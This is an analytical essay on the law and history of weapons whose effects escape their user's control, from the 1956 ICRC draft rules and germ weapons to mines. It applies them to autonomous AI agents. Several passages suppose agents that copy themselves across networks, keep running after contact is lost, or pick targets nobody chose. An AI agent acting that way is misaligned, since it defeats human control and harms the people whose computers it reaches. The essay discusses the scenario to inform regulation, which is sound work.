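# Weapons That Escape Their User's Control: Law, History and Autonomous AI Agents

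## What it means for a weapon to escape its user's control

In 1956 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws protecting people in war, sent governments draft rules on the safety of civilians. One chapter was titled "Weapons with uncontrollable effects". Earlier treaties had dealt with particular weapons, such as gas or sea mines, but this chapter grouped weapons by what can happen after someone releases them. In this sense, a weapon escapes control when its effects spread further, last longer or fall on other targets than its user (a person, an armed force or a state) chose, and the user cannot call them back. Germs and mines were the obvious examples in 1956. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves between computers without a person's help, came later, and autonomous AI agents may also belong in the category.

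### The draft of 1956 and its failure

Article 14 of the *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1957; University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) banned the use of weapons whose harmful effects could spread to an unforeseen degree or escape from their users' control, "either in space or in time", and so endanger civilians. It named incendiary, chemical, bacteriological and radioactive agents, but only as examples. It also banned the use of delayed-action weapons whose effects civilians were liable to feel. Because the rule covered weapons whose effects could escape, a user who aimed carefully and meant no harm to civilians would still break it by using a weapon of that kind.

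Article 15 was milder. Its first paragraph required armies that laid mines to chart the minefields and hand over the charts when the fighting ended. Under its second paragraph, any weapon capable of serious damage to civilians should, "so far as possible", carry a safety device that makes it harmless once it escapes. This is odd, because Article 14 seems to have banned most of the weapons that needed the device. Perhaps the drafters thought the ban did not cover weapons with the device, because they would no longer endanger anyone after escaping.

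Articles 8 and 9 of the draft took a third approach. A commander had to weigh the civilian losses an attack was likely to cause against the military advantage, and had to break off the attack on seeing that it could not meet the conditions. The duty to break off an attack presupposes that the commander can still stop it.

The ICRC presented all this to the International Conference of the Red Cross in New Delhi in October 1957. According to the ICRC's *Final Record Concerning the Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1958), its vice-president F. Siordet explained that the organisation wanted principles that would apply to every weapon, including those not yet invented, and so had deliberately avoided listing lawful and unlawful weapons.

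Delegates debated Article 14 almost entirely as a rule on atomic bombs. Czechoslovakia, Romania, China, East Germany and others wanted it to name nuclear weapons expressly. The Czechoslovak delegate argued that even nuclear tests had already escaped the control of those who carried them out, because the fallout travelled. The Philippines wanted to add a right to use nuclear weapons in self-defence, and Peru wanted to delete the article. General Gruenther of the American Red Cross, who had spent 38 years in the US military, observed that Articles 8, 9, 10 and 14 together virtually prohibited atomic weapons, and said that such a decision belonged to governments. Kunz noted in *The 1956 Draft Rules of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (1959) that Burma and Syria took the same position as the Communist delegations, while Yugoslavia took a separate one.

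Some objections did not concern the bomb. The Dutch delegate thought the draft gave too little weight to the needs of war and would become "one more scrap of paper", weakening respect for the rules that armies did follow. He also pointed out that it would outlaw naval blockades. Colonel Draper, for the United Kingdom, found several legal defects and warned that forcing rules on subjects where states disagree deeply can undo older agreements. The conference unanimously agreed only to pass the draft and the amendments on to governments.

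Governments then mostly kept quiet. Hansard (1960) records that in March 1960 the British MP Elwyn Jones asked the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, why the ICRC had received no reply in almost two years. Jones asked whether the trouble was that Article 14 would amount to a ban on nuclear weapons in a European war. Lloyd replied that this was exactly his point, and that Britain would discuss such a ban only as part of general disarmament. The historical note accompanying the ICRC's *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1956) reports "virtually no reaction by governments", which left the ICRC unable to take the text further.

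The first general rule on escaping weapons failed largely because it covered a weapon that the great powers relied on. Its failure is weak evidence that states rejected the underlying idea, but better evidence that they will resist a broad rule about uncontrollable effects once they see which of their own weapons it covers.

### How the idea entered binding law

The Institute of International Law is a learned society whose resolutions bind no state. Its resolution *The Distinction Between Military Objectives and Non-Military Objects in General*, adopted in Edinburgh in 1969, declares that existing law already prohibits weapons whose destructive effect is too great to limit to specific military objectives or "is otherwise uncontrollable (self-generating weapons)". The resolution does not define "self-generating". The term describes germs well and computer worms even better, though the drafters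 could not have had computer worms in mind.

That same year the ICRC told another Red Cross conference, in Istanbul, that armies should refrain from using weapons whose effects escape their users' control in space or time. The ICRC's *Weapons that may Cause Unnecessary Suffering or have Indiscriminate Effects* (1973), the work of a group of government and other experts, repeated this and added a distinction that lawyers still use. The experts observed that people can use any weapon indiscriminately, and that the sensible response is to forbid that use rather than the weapon. A few weapons, though, are indiscriminate by nature. Others fall in between because their normal or typical use has indiscriminate effects, even if one can imagine a careful exception.

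States finally wrote the idea into a treaty in 1977. Additional Protocol I supplements the Geneva Conventions and belongs to humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought. Article 51(4) describes three kinds of indiscriminate attack:

- under (a), an attack that nobody directs at a specific military objective;
- under (b), an attack with a weapon or method that nobody can direct at one;
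- under (c), an attack with a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.

Weapons that escape their user's control fall mainly under Article 51(4)(c), although the text no longer uses the word "escape". The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* gives the vote on Article 51 as 77 in favour, one against and 16 abstentions. France voted against, complaining that the "very complexity" of paragraph 4 would hamper defence against an invader. It later ratified the Protocol without a reservation on this point.

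A treaty binds only the states that join it, but customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as law, binds other states too. The ICRC's study of customary law repeats the three-part definition as Rule 12, and its commentary reports no official practice to the contrary. Rule 71 of the study concerns the weapon rather than the attack. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes it as covering "the use of weapons which are by nature indiscriminate", and such weapons are unlawful however skilfully someone handles them.

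There is some doubt about the scope of Rule 71. The commentary on Rule 12 traces Rule 71 to limb (b) alone, which covers weapons that cannot be aimed, while the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reads both (b) and (c) into it. Which reading is right may decide whether a weapon that can be aimed at the start but then spreads is banned as indiscriminate by nature. Limb (c) also has less support in treaties than (b), because States copied (a) and (b) into their later agreements on mines and booby-traps but left out (c).

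A bigger difficulty is that (c) forbids effects that the user cannot limit "as required" without stating what is required. In its commentary, the ICRC derives the rule from a "logical argument" that law should prohibit weapons whose effects no one can limit as law demands, but concedes that this "begs the question as to what those limitations are". It then turns to state practice, which it says suggests that the rule covers weapons whose effects are uncontrollable in time and space and likely to strike soldiers and civilians alike. It cites a US Air Force pamphlet that gives biological weapons as the example. This is much the same as Article 14 of the 1956 draft. It settles the extreme case but gives no distance, duration or probability of escape above which a weapon becomes unlawful, which the designer of a new weapon would want to know.

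### Where the missing limits come from

Under humanitarian law, the principle of distinction requires parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at military objectives and never at civilians, but it does not make every civilian death unlawful. The ICRC's 1973 expert study noted that the principle had never ruled out weapons that are aimed at a military target but put nearby civilians at risk.

Proportionality deals with that remaining risk. An attack is unlawful, in the ICRC's summary of Article 51(5)(b), if the attacker may expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "tangible and direct military advantage anticipated". A commander must estimate the harm before the attack, with the information then available, and weigh it against that advantage. For a shell, this means estimating the blast radius and who will be inside it, but for a weapon that spreads,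 the commander must estimate how many people or machines it will reach in total, including those it reaches only through others.

The 1956 rule required a safety device only "so far as possible", but the modern ban on indiscriminate attacks has no such qualification. The ICRC (2020) calls the prohibitions "absolute and not subject to feasibility". On this view, a force may not carry out an indiscriminate attack even if it has no more controllable weapon available.

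The third piece is the weapons review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Before a state adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC explains that the state need only judge the weapon's "normal or expected use", because almost any weapon can be misused unlawfully. This standard is reasonable for a rifle but harder to apply to a weapon that escapes, since one can argue about whether the escape is a misuse, an accident or part of how the weapon normally works. If a program is designed to copy itself onto other machines, its spread to machines that nobody targeted looks much like expected use.

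In a 2026 paper, the ICRC stresses that reviewers should look for reliability, accuracy and predictability in autonomous weapon systems, which select and strike targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. It argues that if the user cannot understand, predict or explain what a system will do, using it is "tantamount to blind firing" and the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC is most worried about machine learning that alters how a weapon works after the attack has begun, and about swarms whose joint behaviour a commander can only express in probabilities. Its position is contested, and the ICRC itself wants a new treaty to make the ban explicit. But the paper is the most developed attempt so far to turn "limited as required" into questions that an engineer could answer.

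### Three ways of escaping

The 1956 phrase "in space or in time" distinguishes two ways a weapon can escape its user's control, and autonomous weapons add a third.

Some weapons escape by spreading. The 1973 ICRC study gives the example of a disease that passes from person to person and so risks a "spreading and persistent epidemic" far from where someone released it.

Other weapons escape their user's control by staying active long after they are deployed. At the 1957 New Delhi conference, twelve years after the Second World War, the Danish delegate said there were still many active mines in Danish waters, according to the ICRC record.

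A weapon can also escape its user's control when it selects its own targets. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until something below matches its stored target profile, then strikes it. The user often does not know beforehand what it will hit.

The ICRC says that users of autonomous weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will set off a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. It concludes that, when activating the weapon, the commander must judge whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. That judgement is manageable only if limits on the types of target, the area and the time narrow the possibilities in advance. Unlike a weapon that escapes control by spreading or lasting, one that chooses its own targets may stay where its user put it, for as long as planned, and still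 hit something the user would never have picked.

Real weapons combine lasting, spreading and selecting targets. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because the victim's footstep or the ship's hull triggers them and no soldier decides on the explosion. A mine therefore lasts and, in a crude way, selects its target. A computer worm spreads, and it may also last for years on machines whose owners never clean them. These problems are still worth separating because their remedies differ. A timer that disables the weapon does a lot to limit how long it lasts. It does less to limit a fast-spreading weapon, which may finish spreading before the timer runs out, and nothing to stop a weapon from attacking the wrong target in the first minute.

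### The arithmetic of spreading

Of the three, only spreading can be described with simple mathematics. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new infections that each infection produces. For a computer worm, R is the average number of new copies that each copy produces.

Suppose a user releases one copy. On average it produces R further copies, each of those produces R more, which makes R² in the next round, and so on. Counting the original, the average total is

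1 + R + R² + R³ + …

If T is this sum, multiplying every term by R gives the same series without its leading 1, so RT = T − 1 and T = 1/(1 − R). This holds as long as R is below 1 and stays the same from round to round. If R is 1 or more, the terms don't shrink and the sum grows without end. Only a shortage of hosts or intervention by other people can then limit the outbreak.

The table shows the totals for three values of R and how they change if the user has underestimated R by five per cent.

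| R as the user estimated it | Average total cases | Average total if R is really 5% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | no limit (R is about 1.04) |

If the true value of R is 5 per cent higher than the user's estimate, the error hardly matters at an estimate of 0.5, but it nearly doubles the outbreak at 0.9 and removes the bound on its size at 0.99. A small error in R changes the total by roughly that error divided by (1 − R)², which means multiplying the error by 4 when R is 0.5, by 100 when it is 0.9 and by 10,000 when it is 0.99. Measuring the spread of something among strangers' bodies or computers to within 5 per cent would be excellent, so a user whose estimate is near 1 doesn't really know whether R is above or below 1.

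Even if the user knew R exactly, the total number of cases would be uncertain, because these figures are averages. If each case produces new ones independently and at random (in the simplest model, following a Poisson distribution), the standard deviation of the total is the square root of R/(1 − R)³. That is 30 cases around an average of 10 when R is 0.9, and nearly 1,000 around an average of 100 when R is 0.99. At the higher value, more than a third of releases would produce no second case, and a few would produce thousands. A user might test the weapon several times, see it die out quickly each time, and wrongly conclude that it always will.

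Anyone who must promise that a weapon's effects will be limited, whether to a reviewing lawyer or under the proportionality test, needs an estimate of expected harm, which is the expected number of cases multiplied by the harm in each. If R is well below 1, the user can calculate this and leave a margin. Near 1 the margin has to be enormous, and at 1 or above the user can't put a figure on civilian harm without counting everyone the weapon could reach. R depends partly on the weapon's design, which the user controls, but the user has to guess at the other factors, such as how many people have immunity or how many computers lack a security update, and how quickly defenders react.

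R counts infections and does not measure damage. The part of a worm that spreads is distinct from the payload, the part that does the damage, so a worm with a high R may do little harm on most of the computers it enters if its payload acts on only one kind of machine. Conversely, a mine makes no new mines, so its R is 0 and the formula gives a total of exactly one, but that mine may still kill a fisherman decades after the war.

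### AI agents and the four positions

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, with little or no human direction. A user who tells an agent to attack a computer network supplies the goal, and the agent works out the steps. The agent could in principle escape in all three ways, by copying itself to other machines, by continuing to run after its user has lost contact, and by picking targets the user had not thought of. Its R would be harder to estimate than an ordinary worm's, because a worm repeats a fixed method while an agent may change its method as it goes.

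It is less clear whether the law described above applies to an AI agent that reads text and types commands. The autonomous weapons in the ICRC paper apply force to people and objects in response to sensors that register things like heat, movement or radar signals. An AI agent may never do this, and the same agent may be used mostly for ordinary office tasks.

People who think autonomous AI agents could escape control can draw on four positions, each based on a different weapon or body of law. The first is to ban self-spreading agents, as states have banned biological weapons, on the grounds that users cannot promise to limit the effects of either. The second is to require time limits or off switches in AI agents, much as a 1907 convention required mines and torpedoes to have mechanisms that made them harmless once they were out of control. The third is to judge each attack separately, on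 the grounds that self-spreading programs can differ greatly in their effects. The worm Stuxnet sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, while NotPetya, a later worm, did damage around the world. The fourth is to hold those who build or release AI agents liable for the harm they cause, on the grounds that the agents may not be weapons at all.

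## The case for prohibition, argued from biological weapons

People who would ban self-spreading AI agents outright, as states have banned germ weapons, build their case on a difference between germs and artillery. An artillery officer chooses the target and the charge before firing, and the effects are over within seconds. Someone who releases a contagious germ also makes every choice beforehand, but the harm depends mostly on other people over the following weeks: who travels, who is already immune, and how soon a doctor recognises the disease.

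1. Humanitarian law allows an attack only if the attacker can limit the weapon's effects as the law requires (customary Rule 12).
2. A user can limit the effects either by working out a ceiling on them before release or by stopping the weapon afterwards.
3. With some kinds of weapon, the user can do neither.
4. No amount of care can therefore make the use of such a weapon lawful, and the law should forbid the weapon itself rather than particular attacks with it.

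The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is a factual claim. It is true of a contagious weapon whose reproduction number is near or above 1, but not of one whose reproduction number is reliably far below 1. Anyone who wants to ban a whole kind of weapon has to show that step 3 is normally true of weapons of that kind.

Step 4 supports a ban on using the weapon, but advocates of prohibition usually want to ban making and keeping it too. They need a further reason for that, and the risk of accidents is a good one. A shell that explodes in its depot kills people nearby, whereas a contagious germ that escapes from a laboratory can do everything it would have done in an attack. People are therefore at risk even if the government that keeps the germ sincerely intends never to use it.

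### Japan's germ attacks in China

The best-known case of a germ weapon harming the side that used it comes from Japan's war in China. Unit 731, a secret Japanese army unit in occupied Manchuria led by the military doctor Ishii Shiro, developed germ weapons and killed prisoners in experiments. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005) traces how the unit and its sister units later used the weapons in the field.

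Japan's early attacks mostly disappointed their planners. On 27 October 1940, bombers flying at 200 metres dropped plague-infected fleas on the city of Ningbo, along with grain and cotton to carry the fleas to the ground. The first victim died on the fourth day. The authorities sealed off the district, and the outbreak ended on 2 December after 106 deaths. Tsuneishi considers the attack a military failure given the risk to the bombers. An attack on Jinhua a month later caused no plague. In February 1941 Ishii told his superior that spreading disease on purpose was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". When Changde was attacked later that year, its defenders kept casualties below ten.

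In 1942 the army shifted its biological attacks from cities to the battlefield. During the Zhejiang campaign, which began that April, Ishii's men spread disease, mainly cholera, on a much larger scale. Japanese troops then overran the contaminated area. More than 10,000 of them became casualties and more than 1,700 died, mostly of cholera.

These figures come from one Japanese medic, whom American forces captured at the end of 1944. He said he had seen the statistics at a unit headquarters in Nanjing, and he believed the true death toll was considerably higher because officers routinely understated bad numbers. He gave this second-hand account under interrogation, so there is little reason to trust the exact totals. But Tsuneishi also reports that the army's general staff lost all confidence in germ weapons after 1942, which would be hard to explain if the losses had been trivial.

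The medic's numbers cover only Japanese soldiers. Chinese deaths are harder to count, partly because the Japanese authorities destroyed records after the surrender. *Japan*, by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that all of Japan's germ attacks together killed tens of thousands of Chinese people, and perhaps as many as 200,000. That is far more than the tolls Tsuneishi gives for individual cities, so either the rural attacks were much deadlier than the urban ones, or the higher estimate is too high, or both.

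The record from 1940 to 1942 supports step 3 better than the Zhejiang disaster would alone. A planner who had studied Ningbo, Jinhua and Changde would have expected small outbreaks that quickly died out, and would have been badly wrong about Zhejiang. Conditions differed in ways that a user can't set. Cholera travels through water and plague through fleas, and a quarantined city is unlike an army on the march.

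Tsuneishi writes that better communication among the troops was the only way to prevent a repeat of the Zhejiang disaster, which suggests that poor staff work was partly to blame. If so, more care would have helped the Japanese soldiers, but a warning passed down their chain of command would have done nothing for the villagers who drank from the same wells.

The programme continued despite the general staff's loss of confidence. The army had learned that the weapon could escape, and it tried to solve the problem through engineering. Ishii's engineers set out to build a more reliable bomb, with an unglazed pottery case that would break open with very little explosive and scatter live plague fleas. They had perfected it by the end of 1944, and early in 1945 the unit was collecting rats and breeding fleas in large numbers.

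### Gruinard Island

Britain's wartime experiments went wrong more slowly. In 1942 and 1943, scientists from the research station at Porton Down tested anthrax bombs on Gruinard, an uninhabited island of about two square kilometres off the north-west coast of Scotland. They tethered sheep downwind of the bombs, and the sheep began to die within days. The tests showed that anthrax released by a bomb could kill.

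The bacterium that causes anthrax can form dormant spores that survive in soil for decades. The scientists could not get the spores out of the ground, and the government closed the island. Anthrax also killed some livestock on the mainland in 1943, probably after a carcass drifted across. In 1986 contractors soaked the contaminated ground with 280 tonnes of formaldehyde diluted in seawater, and a flock of sheep then grazed there without falling ill. A defence minister declared the island safe in April 1990, 48 years after the first test.

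The testers chose the place, date, dose and animals, and no enemy interfered, but they still misjudged how long the effects would last. A ban on use alone would not have prevented this, because nobody was using the weapon against anyone.

### Nixon's renunciation

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), he described the first thorough review of the subject at presidential level. He recalled that officials in the Eisenhower administration had treated the subject as taboo. The written version, *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), adds that the review took more than six months and drew on the military, the intelligence agencies and outside scientists.

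Nixon's stated reason was close to step 3. He said in his written statement that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics and harm the health of future generations. The United States would therefore renounce all methods of biological warfare, limit its research to defence, such as immunisation and safety measures, and prepare to dispose of its stocks.

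On the same day, Nixon reaffirmed that the United States would never be the first to use lethal chemical weapons and extended the promise to incapacitating ones. But he kept the chemical stockpile, so the country could still retaliate in kind, whereas he gave up biological weapons even for retaliation. Uncontrollability would explain the difference, since a biological weapon might start an epidemic while a chemical agent drifts and then disperses. A low opinion of biological weapons' usefulness would also explain it.

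### What the two treaties forbid

Two treaties deal with germ weapons, and they forbid different things. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods of warfare", but it does not restrict research, production or stockpiling. Many states reserved the right to reply in kind when they joined, so in practice the Protocol was a promise not to use these weapons first, which is how Nixon described it.

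Tsuneishi calls Japan's attacks on Chinese cities a direct violation of the Protocol. Strictly speaking, Japan had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970. The United States ratified it in 1975. Tsuneishi also repeats a story that the signing of the Protocol first convinced Ishii that Japan needed germ weapons. If the story is true, Ishii took the ban as evidence that the weapons worked.

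The Biological Weapons Convention, which states opened for signature in 1972 and which came into force in 1975, applies in peace as well as war. Under Article I, members undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep two things:

- germs and toxins (poisons that living things make) "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification;
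- weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

| | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Using germ weapons in war | Forbidden, though many states kept a right to retaliate | Not named in Article I; members declared in 1996 that any use would break it |
| Developing, making and keeping them | Allowed | Forbidden |
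| Passing them to others | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Existing stocks | Allowed | Members had nine months to destroy them or turn them to peaceful purposes |
| Chemical weapons | Use forbidden | A promise to go on negotiating |
| Inspections | None | None |

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans germs held in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than listing specific germs. A laboratory may keep a small sample of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it could not justify a tonne of dried spores. Lawyers call this test a general-purpose criterion. It lets the ban cover germs that nobody has yet made without restricting ordinary medicine.

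In the Convention's preamble, the member states declare that they want to rule out completely the use of germs as weapons, that such use would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", and that weapons of this sort are weapons of mass destruction. They do not mention effects that escape the user's control, although Nixon had given that reason three years earlier. The Convention is therefore a good precedent for the kind of ban that advocates want on uncontrollable weapons, but a weaker one for basing that ban on the loss of control.

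### Anthrax and the limits of the argument

People catch anthrax from spores and rarely from one another, so its reproduction number among humans is close to 0. That is why the 1979 leak from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk killed people downwind but started no epidemic. Toxins such as botulinum cannot reproduce at all. If states banned biological weapons because they spread without limit, it is hard to see why the ban covers anthrax and toxins.

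One reply is that anthrax escapes in time rather than in space, as it did at Gruinard. This is true, but the two kinds of escape differ in how bad they can get. Suppose that contaminated ground infects h people in the first year and that a fraction s of the spores survives from each year to the next. If people go on using the ground as before, the total number infected over all the years is

h(1 + s + s² + s³ + …) = h/(1 − s)

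This is the same sum as for an outbreak, with s in place of R. If 95 per cent of the spores survive each year, the ground eventually infects 20 times as many people in total as it did in the first year. When s is near 1, an error in it distorts the total as much as an error in R would. But dormant spores can only die off, so s cannot rise above 1 as R can. A fence also brings the number of new infections close to zero, which is roughly how the British government dealt with Gruinard. A user could therefore calculate a ceiling for anthrax, though a high and unreliable one, so Step 3 applies to anthrax only in part.

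The better reply is that a ban has to cover more than the weapons that justify it. Suppose the Convention had allowed germs that do not pass between people. An inspector or a spy looking at a fermentation plant would have to work out which organism was inside, and the same staff could switch to plague within weeks. A state with a lawful anthrax programme would keep the bombs, test ranges and trained people that a contagious weapon needs. Forbidding the whole class draws a line that everyone can easily see. The ICRC reasons in much the same way about autonomous weapons that target people. In its questions and answers on military AI, it observes that armies could in theory use anti-personnel mines lawfully but overwhelmingly have not, and it concludes that outright prohibition is the most practical solution.

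This reply works, but it drops the original claim that no lawful use exists. It argues instead that lawful uses are rare and could be given up with little loss, and that permitting them would make the ban hard to enforce. That argument depends on how much people lose when a ban also covers harmless members of the class. They lost very little when germ weapons were banned, because the Convention exempts vaccines and protective research. A software ban could take away much more, since a lot of ordinary software copies itself between machines, for example to install updates or handle heavier traffic. Such a ban would have to define its class much more narrowly than "programs that copy themselves".

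### Did states ban germ weapons because they had no use for them?

Historians give less flattering reasons for the ban than Nixon did. Jonathan Tucker's detailed history of the American decision describes officials who doubted that germs had much military value. Germs act after days of incubation, depend on the weather and may infect the side that releases them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled Nixon saying in private that America would respond to one with nuclear weapons. Germs were also a cheap means of mass killing, and a state with an expensive nuclear arsenal had good reason to want a ban that would keep them from everyone else.

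Parts of the public record fit this account. In his written statement, Nixon assured Americans that the decision would not leave them "vulnerable to surprise" by an enemy who cheats, and that intelligence agencies would keep watching foreign programmes. He would have found it hard to give that assurance about a weapon the country relied on.

When historians cite the low military value of biological weapons, defenders of prohibition can answer that this is largely the same fact as their uncontrollability, because a commander has little use for a weapon that cannot be timed, aimed or stopped. The Japanese general staff lost confidence in germ weapons after Zhejiang for this reason, without pressure from any treaty.

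Nuclear weapons weaken this otherwise persuasive argument. Their fallout drifts across borders and lasts for years, yet no state that owns them has joined the 2017 treaty prohibiting them. The ICRC's 1956 draft, which covered nuclear weapons, failed, while the Convention, which left them out, succeeded sixteen years later. States seem to accept a ban on a weapon with uncontrollable effects only when they can also do without the weapon.

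Chemical weapons do not settle which explanation is right, because both predict that states would ban them later than biological weapons. Armies had used chemical weapons on a huge scale in the First World War and could control them better than germs, and states did not agree to a full ban until 1993. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately because agreement on them looked easier, and the Soviet Union opposed separating the two until 1971.

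None of this shows that the argument for prohibition is wrong. Governments can adopt a sound rule for selfish reasons, and whether step 3 is true of a weapon doesn't depend on what Nixon privately thought. But the history does suggest that states will readily give up AI agents that escape their user's control if they consider such agents useless, and will hesitate if the agents turn out to be effective. Even then, the richest states might want a ban for the same reason that a nuclear power wanted one on germs, since self-spreading agents would be cheap to copy and these states have the most computers to lose.

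### The ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons

No state has yet agreed to a treaty that bans a weapon because its software is unpredictable. The ICRC made the most detailed proposal for one in a position paper published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026 with an executive summary and editorial changes. The paper argues that weapons are indiscriminate by nature if they are opaque or if they change how they work after activation. This argument has the same structure as the one about germs. More care at launch would not help, because the user lacks the knowledge that care requires.

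The ICRC's certainty about this varies within the March paper. The executive summary states that opacity "potentially" makes such weapons indiscriminate by nature. The main text omits this qualifier for systems whose output a user cannot understand, predict or explain, but then concludes only that complex swarms and similar learning systems would "likely" be indiscriminate. The more cautious wording seems right. People can predict the behaviour of many things they cannot explain, and a weapon tested ten thousand times may be opaque but still behave quite regularly. Such testing is less reassuring when an enemy tries to deceive the weapon, as the ICRC stresses often happens in war.

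The ICRC's proposed treaty has two levels. It would prohibit two groups of autonomous weapons outright: those whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people. It would permit all other autonomous weapons under restrictions:

- limits on the types of target;
- limits on how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates;
- use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent;
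- human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time, or a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism where necessary.

Only the first prohibition is based on the argument about uncontrollable effects. The ban on weapons that target people is based mainly on how hard it is for a machine to recognise someone who is surrendering or wounded, and on an ethical objection to letting machines decide who dies. An AI agent that attacks computer networks would not normally raise either problem.

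The ICRC says armies now use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and almost always supervised by a human who can intervene. A ban on unpredictable weapons would therefore restrict armies rather little at the moment, and the ICRC wants states to act before that changes. It cites two bans adopted before the weapons were in wide use, on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers in 1995, as among the most effective in the history of disarmament. Both bans succeeded, but successful bans are also the ones people remember. In 1899 states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, and the great powers let that rule lapse once aircraft proved valuable.

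States discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs the technology. Delegates instead gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

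### What a ban on self-copying agents would need

Even if states adopted everything the ICRC asks for, the treaty would probably not cover an AI agent that copies itself across the internet. The ICRC's definition covers only weapons that apply force, and a software agent may never do so. The ICRC discusses cyber operations separately in its questions and answers. It says that humanitarian law already limits them in armed conflict, and that states would need additional rules if they interpreted the law too narrowly to protect civilians. Anyone who wants to extend the ban to agents must therefore first show that disabling a computer or destroying data can count as applying force.

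The ICRC's president used broader language, telling the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon, technology or method of war should take the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). "Technology or method" would cover an AI agent without any argument over whether it uses force. But this is a principle, and a treaty would still need a definition.

Copying creates a further difficulty. In the ICRC's view, each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes something, it carries out a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. The commander of a drone with six missiles must therefore vouch in advance for at most six attacks. An agent that copies itself has no such maximum. If every copy's actions trace back to the first activation, the user must vouch at that moment for an unknown number of attacks by an unknown number of copies,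 which looks impossible if the copying has no limit. If they do not trace back, the later copies attack without any human having activated them, and the rule applies to no one. The first reading fits the ICRC's insistence that humans remain responsible, and it leads almost directly to a prohibition.

A ban would also have to distinguish opacity from spread, which the analogy with biological weapons tends to confuse. Even a completely opaque agent may do limited harm if its user runs it on a closed network, while a worm of a few hundred lines that any programmer can read may reach machines all over the world. An agent that is opaque and also spreads is worse than either, because nobody can calculate how far it will go or what it will do there. The ICRC's argument is about opacity. The argument from biological weapons is about spread, so it doesn't support a ban on every opaque agent, which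 would cover most modern AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention may be a better model than the ICRC's proposal. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, whereas the Convention applies "in any circumstances" and requires each member to forbid the same conduct by people on its territory. This matters because a criminal or a careless researcher could release an autonomous agent in peacetime. The Convention's general-purpose criterion would also let a treaty target agents built to copy themselves onto other people's computers without permission, while sparing ordinary tools that share most of their parts.

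However, the part of that criterion concerning quantity does not transfer to software. The Convention looks at both types and quantities, and the quantity of a germ helps show whether its purpose is peaceful, because a vaccine laboratory has no need for a tonne of anthrax. Software can be copied at will, so a researcher who keeps a single self-spreading agent to study defences has the whole weapon. A treaty on agents would need some other test of peaceful purpose. The obvious candidate is containment. The treaty could require researchers to keep such an agent only on machines with no outside connection, much as laboratories handle dangerous germs behind sealed doors.

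This argument assumes that step 3 is true of AI agents, meaning that a user cannot set an upper limit on their spread before releasing them. The evidence for germs came from outbreaks and contaminated ground, but for agents it has to come from other sources, including experiments in which researchers released AI-driven worms on closed test networks.

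## The case for built-in limits, argued from mines and torpedoes

People who favour built-in limits think designers can often cap a weapon's effects. Where designers can't, prohibition makes sense. Supporters of limits would let a weapon leave its user's control if it is built to become harmless soon afterwards. Nobody then has to find it, signal it or even remember that it exists. A ban gives up a weapon's lawful uses along with its unlawful ones, whereas a limit only stops the weapon from staying dangerous for longer than its user wanted. States first wrote this idea into a treaty in 1907, after mines from the Russo-Japanese War had spent three years sinking other countries' ships.

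### The mines off Port Arthur

Chatham House describes the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 as the first in which navies used mines extensively. The two sides laid some 3,000 to 5,000 mines around Port Arthur, a Russian naval base in Manchuria, according to a US Navy memorandum in the US Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906). Chains held the mines in place, but the chains rusted or wore through, especially in winter storms. If a chain broke near the mine, the mine rose to the surface, where a lookout could see it in calm weather. If the chain broke near the seabed, its weight kept the mine under water and out of sight.

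Ships reported only 100 to 150 drifting mines, which the navy took to be a small share of the total. It listed 19 ships that such mines had sunk between 1904 and 1906. In September 1905, just after the war ended, an American squadron passed safely along the Chinese coast. An hour later, a merchant steamer on the same course hit a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people.

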